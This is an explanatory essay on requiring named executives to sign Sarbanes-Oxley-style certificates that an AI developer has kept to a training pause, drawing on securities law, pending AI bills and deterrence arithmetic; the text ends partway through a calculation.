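# Personal compliance certifications for AI training pauses, modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley

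## What people would sign, and the law the idea comes from

A personal compliance certification is a written statement by a named person that an organisation has followed a rule. That person can be punished if the statement is false. The best-known example comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US securities law that since 2002 has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company to certify the accuracy of its financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. Similar certifications could be used to enforce a pause in AI development. If a government ordered AI developers to stop training their most powerful models for a time, or if the developers promised to stop, senior people at each company would sign statements at regular intervals that the company had kept to the pause.

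Some people expect that an executive who must sign a compliance certification will refuse to break the pause or to let colleagues break it. Others expect it to do little except make honest staff anxious, since a developer willing to train in secret is presumably willing to lie about it. A middle position is that signatures become worth having once inspections, chip records or outside audits can reveal a false one.

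### What a pause forbids, and why outsiders cannot see a breach

An AI model acquires its abilities during training. The model is a very large file of numbers called weights. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips work in parallel for weeks or months, feeding the model text, images or practice tasks and adjusting the weights after each batch so that its answers improve. A frontier run is meant to produce a model at least as good as the best in existence. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

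The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte of California, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion). An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip of the past few years, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so thirty thousand of them would need a little over three months to reach the threshold. The bill's count includes later work on the same model, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward on practice tasks), so a developer can pass the threshold without starting a new model.

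A training pause is a commitment or legal order under which an AI developer stops training models of a stated kind for a stated time. Prohibited training is any training the terms forbid. Most designs still allow the use of existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. Data centres keep running under such a pause, which is a large part of why it is hard to check.

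The terms can set the limit by computation, which a signer can check against a number, or by the capability or danger of the resulting system, which a signer has to judge. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has elements of both. It sets limits on development and defines "dangerous AI activities" by whether they substantially increase the risk of a superintelligence. Development that exceeds the limits without authorisation from the treaty's international agency is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose. An engineer could sign with some confidence that no run passed a given number of operations. It is much harder to sign that nothing the team did substantially raised the risk of superintelligence, because two honest engineers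 could disagree about it.

From outside, a data centre that is training a model looks much like one that is answering users' questions. Both draw a great deal of power and can use the same chips, and a developer can switch a machine from one job to the other with a software command. A satellite company or an electricity supplier can establish that the building exists and roughly how much power it uses, but the evidence of what the chips are doing is in scheduling logs, code and internal messages, all of which the developer holds. A finished training run can also stay hidden, because it produces a file that the company can keep for its own use for months. The public might first suspect a breach when the company released a surprisingly good model, and even then the company could credit a better method or an older run.

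Some people inside the company would know about a run on the scale described above, because it ties up tens of thousands of chips for months, and somebody has to allocate them, prepare the data and approve the spending. The case for certification starts from the gap between what insiders know and what outsiders can find out.

### The proposal

The law or agreement that set up the pause would name certain roles at each developer. Obvious candidates are the chief executive, the head of research and whoever controls the allocation of chips. Some versions also include the engineers who launch the training runs. Perhaps every quarter, each of these people would sign a statement that, to their knowledge, the company and its affiliates had not begun, continued or resumed any prohibited training during that period. The statement would go to a regulator. If it was false, the regulator or a prosecutor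 could pursue the signer personally as well as the company.

The pause already forbids the training, but a company can break that rule without any one employee having clearly broken it. A prosecutor would have to show who ordered the run and what that person understood about it, in an organisation where decisions pass through meetings, chat threads and budget approvals. A certificate establishes in advance that a named person made a specific statement on a specific date. It also creates a second offence, lying on the certificate, which may be easier to prove than ordering the run. Whether the prospect of prosecution for a false certificate changes anyone's behaviour is an empirical question, and the closest large body of experience comes from Sarbanes-Oxley.

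The effect of a certification law depends heavily on the mental state it requires, meaning what a signer must have known or intended for a false certificate to be an offence. If the law punishes only knowing falsehood, an executive whom nobody told is not liable, which gives executives a reason to prefer not being told. A negligence standard also covers executives who should have found out. Congress handled this problem differently in each of three provisions of the 2002 Act.

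### Why Congress acted in 2002

The Act followed two enormous accounting frauds. Enron, an energy-trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-the-books partnerships. WorldCom, a telephone company, disclosed in June 2002 that it had booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments, and filed for bankruptcy the following month. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited both. Jeffrey Skilling, who had run Enron until August 2001, told a congressional hearing in February 2002 that he had believed the company was financially strong on the day he left.

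Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, securities fraud was already a crime, and officers already signed their companies' annual reports. But a chief executive could say that the accounts were the accountants' responsibility, and a prosecutor then had to prove otherwise with evidence from inside a very complicated company. Congress wanted to remove that defense. The Senate passed the final bill 99 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed it on July 30, 2002.

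### Section 302: the long certificate

Section 302 appears in the US Code under the heading *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*. In it Congress directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, to make the principal executive officer and the principal financial officer certify every annual and quarterly report that the company files. The SEC did so in its Rule 13a-14. The officers certify six things:

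1. They have reviewed the report.
2. To their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out nothing whose absence would make it misleading. (A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would care about it.)
3. To their knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results in all material respects.
4. They are responsible for the company's internal controls. They have designed these so that material information reaches them from others in the company, particularly while the report is in preparation. They have evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report, and the report contains their conclusions.
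5. They have disclosed to the outside auditors and to the audit committee of the board all significant deficiencies in the controls, and have identified for the auditors any material weakness, which is a flaw serious enough that a significant error could go unnoticed. They have also disclosed any fraud, however small, that involves management or employees with a significant role in the controls.
6. They have indicated in the report whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation, including any corrective action.

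The words about the officer's knowledge qualify only the statements on the report's accuracy. The other statements concern what the officer has personally done, so the officer can't easily plead ignorance. The passage on controls probably matters most. An executive who has certified building a system to bring bad news to senior management, and testing it in the past three months, will find it hard to claim later that nobody mentioned the fraud. In response, many companies also collect signed statements from lower-ranking employees, a practice called sub-certification, which Section 302 itself does not require.

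A certificate for a training pause could copy this structure fairly closely. The signer would review a record of the quarter's large computing jobs and certify that, to the signer's knowledge, none was prohibited. The controls would be a system that logs each job on the company's chips and flags any that approach the threshold. The disclosures would cover unexplained chip use and any attempt by staff to conceal a run. But Section 302 also depends on institutions that already existed in 2002, including accounting standards to define a fair presentation, and auditors and audit committees to receive the disclosures. The equivalents for AI training are at best half built, so an early signer would be certifying compliance with rules that the industry and its regulators were still working out.

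Congress also guarded against two ways of getting around the certificate. A company cannot lessen the legal force of its officers' statements by reincorporating outside the United States. Section 303 forbids officers, and anyone acting under their direction, to mislead or pressure the company's auditor. A pause would need versions of both rules, and the first would have to be broader because a developer can rent chips in another country without moving its headquarters.

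Section 302 specifies no penalty. The SEC enforces it through civil cases, in which it can seek fines and orders barring a person from serving as an officer of a public company. Section 302 applies only to companies that file periodic reports with the SEC, so the officers of a privately held AI developer sign nothing under it. It could already cover a training pause in one narrow case. If a public company claimed in its annual report that it was keeping a pause, and the claim was false and material, the officers' ordinary certificate would cover that falsehood.

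### Section 906: the short certificate

*Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), a section of the US Code's criminal title, requires a second certificate. The same two officers attach it to every periodic report that contains financial statements. They certify only that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and that the information in the report fairly presents, in all material respects, the company's financial condition and results. This certificate does not cover controls or disclosures to auditors.

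The officers also cannot add "to my knowledge", but the penalties depend on what they knew. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so willfully, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years.

Both tiers require that the officer knew the report fell short, and Congress did not define what "willfully" adds. In other criminal statutes, courts often take the word to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A chief executive who knowingly signs a false certificate under the criminal code very likely knows that this is illegal, so the higher tier may cover nearly everyone the lower one does. For deterrence, the knowledge requirement matters more than the maximum sentence. Twenty years is frightening, but it applies only if the government can prove the officer's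 state of mind. An officer who was merely careless commits no offence under Section 906, though a court may treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge.

The heading of Section 906 refers to a failure to certify, but its penalty clause covers only a person who "certifies". On the face of the text, an officer who refuses to sign commits no crime under the section, although the company's filing is then defective. In a training pause, a missing signature could be the most useful signal, since a research head who will not sign may know of a training run that violates the pause. The drafters of a pause would therefore need to set their own consequence for refusal, perhaps an immediate inspection.

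### Section 304: pay, and *SEC v. Jensen*

Section 304 applies to the same two officers but requires no signature. If misconduct leads to a material breach of the reporting rules and the company has to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus or other incentive-based or equity-based pay they received from the company in the 12 months after it first issued the faulty document. They must also give the company any profit they made from selling its securities in those months.

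The text does not say whose misconduct counts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, addressed this in *SEC v. Jensen* in 2016. The SEC had accused Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve of improperly reporting revenue as chief executive and chief financial officer of Basin Water, a California maker of groundwater treatment systems that had restated its results. A judge found for both men without a jury, but the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because the SEC had been entitled to a jury. The court also held that officers must repay under Section 304 even if the misconduct was not their own, because misconduct by the company is enough. It further held that Rule 13a-14 allows the SEC to sue an officer who signs a false certificate, as well as one who fails to sign.

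On the court's reading, Section 304 avoids Section 906's problem of proof, because the SEC need not show what the chief executive knew. A similar rule for a training pause would give every senior executive a financial reason to look for prohibited runs, including runs that other people had started. It would need a different trigger, though. A restatement is a formal, dated event that the company itself usually announces. A breach of a pause has no equivalent, so an official body would have to find that prohibited training took place. Having to repay twelve months of bonuses and profits from share sales might also matter little to a founder who has held the same shares for a decade and sold none that year.

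### What AI developers' officers sign or state today

President Donald Trump and six executives from leading US developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, but the Accord is a safety document, not a certificate. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" here is the president's preferred name for AI in general, and the Accord contains no pause (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The document is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Duball described the outcome as continued self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

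The Accord commits each company to four layers of oversight. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems they identify. This closely resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley arrangement for financial reporting, but without the officers' certificate. The chief executives who signed the Accord made promises about future conduct. They did not affirm that anything has or has not happened, and there is no penalty for breaking the promises. According to Mascellino, Trump called the Accord morally binding, and its text says that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

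In December, the six companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. From 2017 to 2020, Clayton chaired the SEC, the agency that enforces Section 302. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment to a board review is even weaker, since the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies "aim to" hold a committee meeting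 by the end of January. The same statement describes controls meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor hired to review those controls would study how models behave, and might not notice, or have a duty to report, that the company had trained a model it had agreed not to train.

State law goes further by punishing false statements. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective January 1, 2027, is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for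 reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both laws place these duties and fines on the company, and neither orders a pause. California's legislature came closer to a personal certificate in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The FRONTIER Act would be the first federal statute of this kind, and it would let the government order something very like a training pause. It defines a large frontier developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. For a very large developer, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would publish a safety framework and pay for an annual outside audit. Very large ones would also retain a verification organisation, licensed by the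 Commerce Department, to assess them at least every six months.

The bill requires certifying signatures only from outsiders. The lead auditor would sign to certify the results of the annual audit. The lead partner at the verification organisation would certify that the assessment is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts. No officer or engineer of the developer would certify anything, and the bill's official *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions no such duty. The closest provision is a ban on knowingly false statements in the reports that developers publish when they release a model. The company would pay the fine, which is up to $1 million for each day of violation. Because the reports accompany releases, a company that trained a model in secret and kept it to itself would never have to publish one.

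Section 8 of the House bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill ties that term to events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would ordinarily last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Unless its terms provided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs. It would bind the company's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped the company evade it.

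Violating a Section 8 order would cost up to $10 million a day. A person who willfully violated one, or willfully directed, induced or procured a violation, could go to prison for up to 10 years and be fined up to $1 million, the same limits that Section 906 sets for a knowing false certificate. So a chief executive who ordered a secret run in defiance of a Section 8 order would already face prison without signing anything. A certificate would add most in cases where the run plainly took place but nobody can show who directed it.

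Section 8 does not require a developer under an order to state that it is complying. The Secretary might still be able to require a signed quarterly statement, because an order can make its restrictions depend on specified facts or safeguards, and such a statement could arguably be one of them. It is also uncertain whether an order could cover a new model's first training run before the run passed 10^26 operations. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that many operations and that is available or in use in commerce, and a model partway through its first run may meet neither condition.

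Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If passed, it would override new state obligations on risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among its targets. It would probably also prevent states from adopting their own officers' certificates, because the areas it bars them from regulating include disclosures about a model's training that relate to catastrophic risk.

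## The view that a personal signature deters violations

No law yet requires an AI executive to certify that a training run did not happen, so people who expect such a signature to deter violations argue from the debates over Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002 and just after. The senators who wrote Section 906, the SEC and a few legal scholars all defended certification. The senators wanted to deter executives who weigh the odds before committing fraud, while the SEC was more concerned about busy executives who sign whatever their accountants send them.

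Companies could violate a training pause carelessly or deliberately. A company might exceed a computation limit because it kept poor records, while a hidden frontier run is deliberate, at least on the part of whoever ordered it. Certification could prevent violations in four ways, some of which have no effect on deliberate violators.

### Taking away the excuse of ignorance

Executives accused of fraud often say they didn't know about it. *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions* (Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, 2005) describes Section 302 as an attempt to weaken that defense. If a large fraud is later discovered, an officer who admits knowing about it also admits lying on the certificate. An officer who denies knowing must explain why the internal controls failed, and may have to concede that nobody tested them, which would make another part of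 the certificate false.

The SEC also bars officers from having someone else sign for them under a power of attorney and from changing any of the certificate's wording.

Section 906 still requires proof of knowledge, so Lacey and colleagues go too far in calling the "no idea" defense moot. Their own article mentions that in a minority of federal circuits, a signature on a misleading report does not by itself show guilt, and the officer must have taken an active part in the fraud. Prosecutors can still use the certificate as evidence alongside emails, meeting notes and sub-certifications. In a training pause, a chief executive who had certified that they reviewed the quarter's large computing jobs would struggle to explain missing one that used thirty thousand chips.

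A personal signature deters deliberate violators because it makes conviction more likely once someone discovers the violation. Careless signers have less to fear, since carelessness is not a crime under Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley.

### A reason to look before signing

The SEC's proposal *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (June 2002) predicted that officers who had to certify reports would review them more carefully and take a larger part in preparing them. The agency had acted on a similar belief in 1980, when it began requiring the top officers and a majority of the board to sign the annual report, expecting them to pay more attention to a document they had to sign. In 1998 it proposed that signers also certify that they had read the document and knew of nothing false in it. More commenters opposed that idea than supported it, and many objected to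 the paperwork and the liability. In 2002 the SEC rejected the complaint about paperwork, writing that an official who saw personal involvement in disclosure as an administrative burden "seriously misapprehends" the duty owed to shareholders.

On this view, an executive who is about to sign will ask where the figures came from. Staff who expect the question will check their work and find errors before the report goes out. The SEC's June 2002 proposal did not require officers to look into matters they knew nothing about, but Congress then required more in Section 302. In its final rule (2002), issued that August under the same title, the SEC hoped that regular evaluation of controls would expose weaknesses before a breakdown. It estimated that reading and thinking critically about each report would take five extra hours. If that is roughly right, certification draws senior people's attention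 to the reports and takes very little of their time.

The SEC expected certification to work more by making officers pay attention than by frightening them. Its final rule describes the certificate as a new legal obligation that leaves the standard of liability unchanged. Officers' signatures did not prevent the Enron and WorldCom frauds, which took place while a 1980 rule already required them on annual reports. Defenders of certification can fairly answer that the older signature did not commit anyone to having read the report or tested the controls.

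Having to investigate before signing affects executives who are careless or uninformed, since one who ordered a prohibited run already knows about it. It can still expose a deliberate violator lower in the company. If a head of research is hiding a run from an honest chief executive, the chief executive's questions before each signature create a new risk of discovery.

### A penalty for the person who decides

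Joseph Biden, then a senator from Delaware, wrote the amendment behind Section 906 with Orrin Hatch of Utah. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2002), Biden argued that white-collar crime usually follows a "cost-benefit" analysis, in which the offender weighs the chances of being caught and of going to prison. Biden thought that offenders could, until then, safely assume they would escape both.

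Biden had taken this from hearings of the Senate subcommittee on crime, and later put some of the testimony in the Congressional Record (2003). James Comey, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, warned that criminals could treat fines and probation "merely as a cost of doing their criminal business". Michael Chertoff, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, testified that "businessmen and women want to avoid jail at any cost". Both argued for tougher sentences for white-collar crime in general, but their reasoning extends to certificates because a certificate establishes in advance who will be answerable.

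Shareholders pay for a company's fine, and the executive who chose to break the law may have left by the time it is imposed. Lacey and colleagues give the example of Lockheed, the aircraft maker, which paid $24.8 million in 1995 over the bribery of an Egyptian legislator, twice the $12.4 million it had earned from the related contract. If the fine is only twice the profit, a company that expects to be caught less than half the time can still expect to make money by breaking the law. Prosecutors also indicted two Lockheed employees, who faced a different calculation because a company cannot serve an employee's prison sentence.

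Biden wanted the chair of the board to sign as well, and complained when House and Senate negotiators removed that requirement. He warned that a crooked chief executive could escape the requirement by changing title. A pause law would have the same gap if it listed job titles, so it would do better to require a signature from whoever has the authority to approve large training runs.

Personal punishment is aimed squarely at the deliberate violator. It reaches a careless one only if the law punishes carelessness.

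### What a refusal reveals

A certification requirement can also deter violations through someone other than the violator. If a developer's finance chief suspects a prohibited training run and declines to sign, the missing signature alerts the regulator. The legislative history that Biden entered in the Congressional Record (2003) describes a response from the stock market, where analysts and investors would "take note of the failure" and move their money to companies whose officers had signed.

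Biden also held that an officer could not avoid criminal liability by refusing to sign. Section 906 sets no penalty for refusing, but the Securities Exchange Act has a general criminal provision for willful violations. The Justice Department agreed in a December 2002 letter that this provision applies to an officer who willfully fails to file the certificate. Biden had the letter printed in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763* (2003). On that reading, a guilty officer must lie, confess, or commit a separate offense by not filing, which would also draw attention to the violation.

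However, a pause rule would be a poor one if it threatened honest doubters with prison for not signing, because some of them would sign to be safe.

On June 27, 2002, before the Act passed, the SEC imposed a milder requirement, ordering top officers at 945 large companies to certify their latest reports under oath or explain why they could not. Most certified by the August deadline. Some companies, including Nicor and Bristol-Myers Squibb, restated their earnings, according to Lacey and colleagues.

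HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was on the SEC's list, and its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, signed the certification. Prosecutors later alleged that the certification was false and that the company had inflated its income by as much as $2.7 billion. According to the indictment, some accounting staff and senior officers "balked" after August 2002 at making false entries and certifying false statements. Scrushy and the others then allegedly agreed to invent reasons for lower revenue so they could stop inflating the figures. A jury acquitted Scrushy, but fifteen other people had pleaded guilty.

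If the indictment is right about the staff, the certificates interfered with a deliberate fraud by frightening people needed to carry it out. But the alleged plan was to let the fraud gradually end without telling anyone. A refusal to sign alerts outsiders only if the signer's statement, or its absence, goes directly to the regulator rather than through the boss. And if everyone whose signature the law requires is willing to lie, no one will refuse, so the regulator will have no refusal to notice.

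### The deterrence calculation

Biden's cost-benefit offender can be written as an inequality. A person violates the rule if

gain > (chance of detection) × (chance of conviction once detected) × (cost of the sanction).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret training run is worth 10 units to the executive who orders it and that a conviction would be a loss of 100 units. If prosecutors discover the run, their chance of convicting the executive is 50% with a signed certificate but only 20% without one, since it is hard to show who ordered the run.

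| Chance of detection | Expected cost without a signature | Expected cost with a signature | Does the signature change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.5 | No, the executive violates either way |
| 30% | 6 | 15 | Yes, the signature deters |
| 60% | 12 | 30 | No, the executive complies either way |

At 30% detection, the signature raises the expected penalty from 6 to 15, which is more than the run is worth. At 5%, it raises the penalty from 1 to 2.5, and the executive still goes ahead. The signature multiplies the expected penalty by 2.5 in both cases, so it adds little when detection is unlikely. With these figures, it changes the decision only when the chance of detection is between 20% and 50%. Even a certificate that guaranteed conviction after detection would raise the expected penalty at 5% detection only to 5, which is still less than the run is worth.

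The figure of 100 for the sanction could reasonably be higher, since nobody knows the right number. If Chertoff is literally right that executives would do almost anything to avoid prison, the figure might be 1,000. The expected penalty would then be 25 even at 5% detection, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the signature would deter. But securities fraud already carried prison terms before 2002, and executives committed it anyway, so either they thought discovery very unlikely or they feared prison less than Chertoff supposed. The gain could also be much larger than 10 for a founder who believes that one more training run will decide which company leads the industry.

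The people who help with a run may gain much less from it than its leader. Suppose an engineer would gain 2 from going along and faces the same sanction and odds of detection as the leader. At 5% detection, a signature raises the engineer's expected penalty from 1 to 2.5, which gives the engineer a reason to refuse. Certification might therefore stop a run that its leader still wants, if the leader needs the engineer.

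The calculation treats the chance of detection as fixed. That is reasonable when an executive is hiding a training run from outsiders, but less so when a subordinate is hiding one from an honest boss, because the boss's checks before signing may also raise that chance.

### The precedent of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

Lacey and colleagues wrote too early to measure the effects of Sarbanes-Oxley, so they looked at an older law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. The Act made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, and required public companies to keep accurate books and maintain accounting controls. Congress passed it largely because Lockheed had admitted to $38 million in questionable payments, and Lockheed was also the defendant in the Egyptian bribery case eighteen years after the Act passed.

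Lacey and colleagues took this as a warning that Sarbanes-Oxley might also fail to deter misconduct, but they argued that each new law and penalty adds to the risk executives face and should leave fewer of them willing to take it. They gave the example of Lockheed, which was planning to buy the defense contractor Titan in 2004 when it noticed possible improper payments by Titan's foreign consultants. Lockheed insisted on a review and joined Titan in informing the SEC. Lacey and colleagues conceded that this may have let Lockheed look virtuous at little expense, since international product sales were less than 2% of Titan's business.

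Their other evidence is weaker. SEC enforcement actions had fallen 14.7% in the latest fiscal year, which they called superficial evidence of deterrence. Fewer cases could mean less fraud or less success in finding it. They also expected the effect of seeing executives in handcuffs on television to wear off. They therefore make only a modest claim for certification, that personal liability makes violations less likely when other laws and active prosecutors also discourage them.

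### The argument for punishing reckless signers

Biden told the Senate that the new law would warn executives to "watch your books, and not bury your heads in the sand". In the same speech, he reassured business that Section 906 would spare officers who acted out of ignorance, mistake, accident or even sloppiness. An earlier draft had covered reckless certification, and he expressed some sympathy for those who had objected to it. The resulting criminal law is meant to make executives check their books, but it mostly punishes those who already know something is wrong.

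*Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2003), a law review comment, argues that Congress should amend the Act to criminalize recklessness. It also proposes merging the certificates of Sections 302 and 906, which it considers redundant and confusing. It defends the tougher standard as efficient because executives would have a reason to make sure the information was accurate, and the total cost of obtaining reliable information would fall. This is plausible, since an officer can usually check a figure far more cheaply than thousands of investors can.

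In criminal law, a reckless person is generally one who knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. In an invented example, a developer's log shows thirty thousand chips busy all quarter on a project with no description. The chief executive asks about it, the head of research says it would be better not to know, and the chief executive signs the certification. Under a knowledge standard, the prosecutor has to prove that the chief executive knew the run was prohibited, or persuade the court that the executive deliberately avoided the truth. The log and the conversation would probably be enough to prove recklessness.

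The change would attach a criminal penalty to neglecting the duty to look, so executives would have much less reason to prefer not being told. It would also help against deliberate liars, because a prosecutor who cannot prove what an executive knew can often prove which warnings the executive saw. If the change raised the chance of conviction in the invented example from 50% to 70%, the signature would begin to deter when the chance of detection reached about 14%, instead of 20%, but it would still fail to deter at 5%.

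A recklessness standard works well for a pause that limits computation, where a warning sign might be an unexplained job in the log. It works badly for a pause that forbids work that substantially raises the danger from AI, because any thoughtful researcher signing the certificate would be aware of some risk that it was false. A jury would later have to decide how much of that risk was justifiable.

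## The view that a signature adds little and frightens honest people

Critics of officers' certificates argue that a crook will sign anything, so the certificate prevents no crime, and that an honest executive will worry so much about signing that useful work suffers. Legal scholars called the Sarbanes-Oxley certification requirement redundant soon after the law passed. The complaint about honest executives was at its strongest in California in 2024, when a state senator proposed requiring AI executives to certify their companies' compliance under penalty of perjury.

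### Officers already signed, and lying was already a crime

Romano (2005) pointed out in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* that officers who signed annual reports before 2002 were already liable for knowingly filing a fraudulent one and for inadequate internal controls. On that account, Section 302 mostly had officers put their names to duties they already owed. An executive willing to falsify the accounts has already accepted the risk of prison, so signing a false certificate is a small further step.

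Lawrence Cunningham, another law professor, made a similar complaint about the whole Act in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Yawn* (2003). Cunningham thought most of it restated existing law and practice with a lot of rhetoric, but conceded in the article's subtitle that it "just might work".

In the spring of 2002, before WorldCom collapsed, a House committee rejected a certification requirement by 30 votes to 29. Romano argues that the requirement became law that summer because of a crisis and an approaching election, although nobody had shown that it would work. Romano judged the early evidence from share prices inconclusive, and noted that it could not show whether certification changed what managers did.

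The same objection applies to a certificate about AI training. A lie about a prohibited run could already fall under at least six federal crimes:

| Federal crime | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001) | A knowing and willful lie about something material, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. No oath is necessary. | Usually 5 years | A developer that made no statement and had no duty to make one |
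| Perjury (18 U.S.C. 1621) | A willful statement that the speaker does not believe, made under oath or in a declaration signed under penalty of perjury | 5 years | Unsworn statements |
| Falsifying records (18 U.S.C. 1519) | Doctoring, hiding or destroying records to obstruct a federal agency's work | 20 years | A secret run whose records are accurate and intact |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States (18 U.S.C. 371) | An agreement between two or more people to obstruct a government function by deceit, and a step toward carrying it out | 5 years | A pause in which the government has no role |
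| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | A scheme to cheat someone out of money or property, using electronic communications | Usually 20 years | A lie told only to keep a regulator away |
| Securities fraud (15 U.S.C. 78j) | A deliberate deception that matters to investors, in connection with buying or selling securities | 20 years | A lie that has nothing to do with a securities transaction |

Section 1001 is the closest existing law. A head of research who knowingly lies to a Commerce Department official about whether the company has begun a prohibited run already commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A new offence of false certification would therefore add little to what prosecutors can already charge. It could raise the maximum sentence, but federal judges often let sentences for overlapping crimes run at the same time.

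However, Section 1001 punishes false statements, and a company that quietly trains a model and files nothing may not have made any statement. Prosecutors could still try to prove a conspiracy, but they would need evidence that people inside the company agreed to deceive the government. A certification rule forces a named person to state every quarter whether the company is complying with the pause. The redundancy argument is therefore much weaker against requiring a signature than against creating a new crime, because a regulator could require signed answers and leave the punishment to Section 1001.

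False statements are harder to prosecute under a voluntary pause, because developers that promise each other, or the public, to stop training are not making statements in a federal matter. The wire fraud statute is little help, because the Supreme Court held in *Kelly v. United States* (2020) that a scheme to interfere with a regulator's decision is not a scheme to take property. The developers could probably bring themselves under Section 1001 by agreeing to file signed statements with a federal agency responsible for AI. That would take no new legislation, and if a company refused, people would ask whether it intended to stop training.

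Romano proposed making the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate optional. Companies whose finances are hard for outsiders to read, such as bank holding companies, might gain from certifying, and others could save the expense. That could work in a stock market, where investors can pay less for the shares of a company that declines to certify. It would work poorly for a training pause, because a pause mainly protects people who own no shares in the developer. A regulator would have to replace the pressure from investors, for instance by inspecting the companies that decline.

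Romano did not think the certificate was harmless, either. The article rejects the idea that the Act's governance rules were merely symbolic and cost companies nothing. Companies had reported considerable expense, and in one survey Romano cited, the cost of being a public company had doubled, although that figure covered the whole Act.

### How careful people respond to personal risk

An officer at a large AI developer can't be certain that a certificate is right. Somebody may have mislabelled a computing job, or several rounds of fine-tuning may together have pushed a model past the limit. A careful officer might refuse the post or ask for more pay. An officer who accepts might hedge every statement or spend weeks with lawyers before signing.

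After Section 304 made bonuses and share-based pay forfeitable, companies appear to have shifted chief executives' pay toward fixed salaries, according to early research by Daniel Cohen and colleagues that Romano cites. If AI developers did something similar for officers who sign certificates, shareholders would be paying to undo part of the deterrent.

How much an honest signer should worry depends mostly on the mental state that the law requires. Take the invented scale from the deterrence calculation, on which a conviction costs the signer 100 units. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a quarter's certificate is false without the signer's knowledge, and a 30% chance that someone discovers the error. Under a law that punishes only knowing falsehood, a court might wrongly convict this honest signer 1% of the time. The expected cost is

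0.05 × 0.30 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.015.

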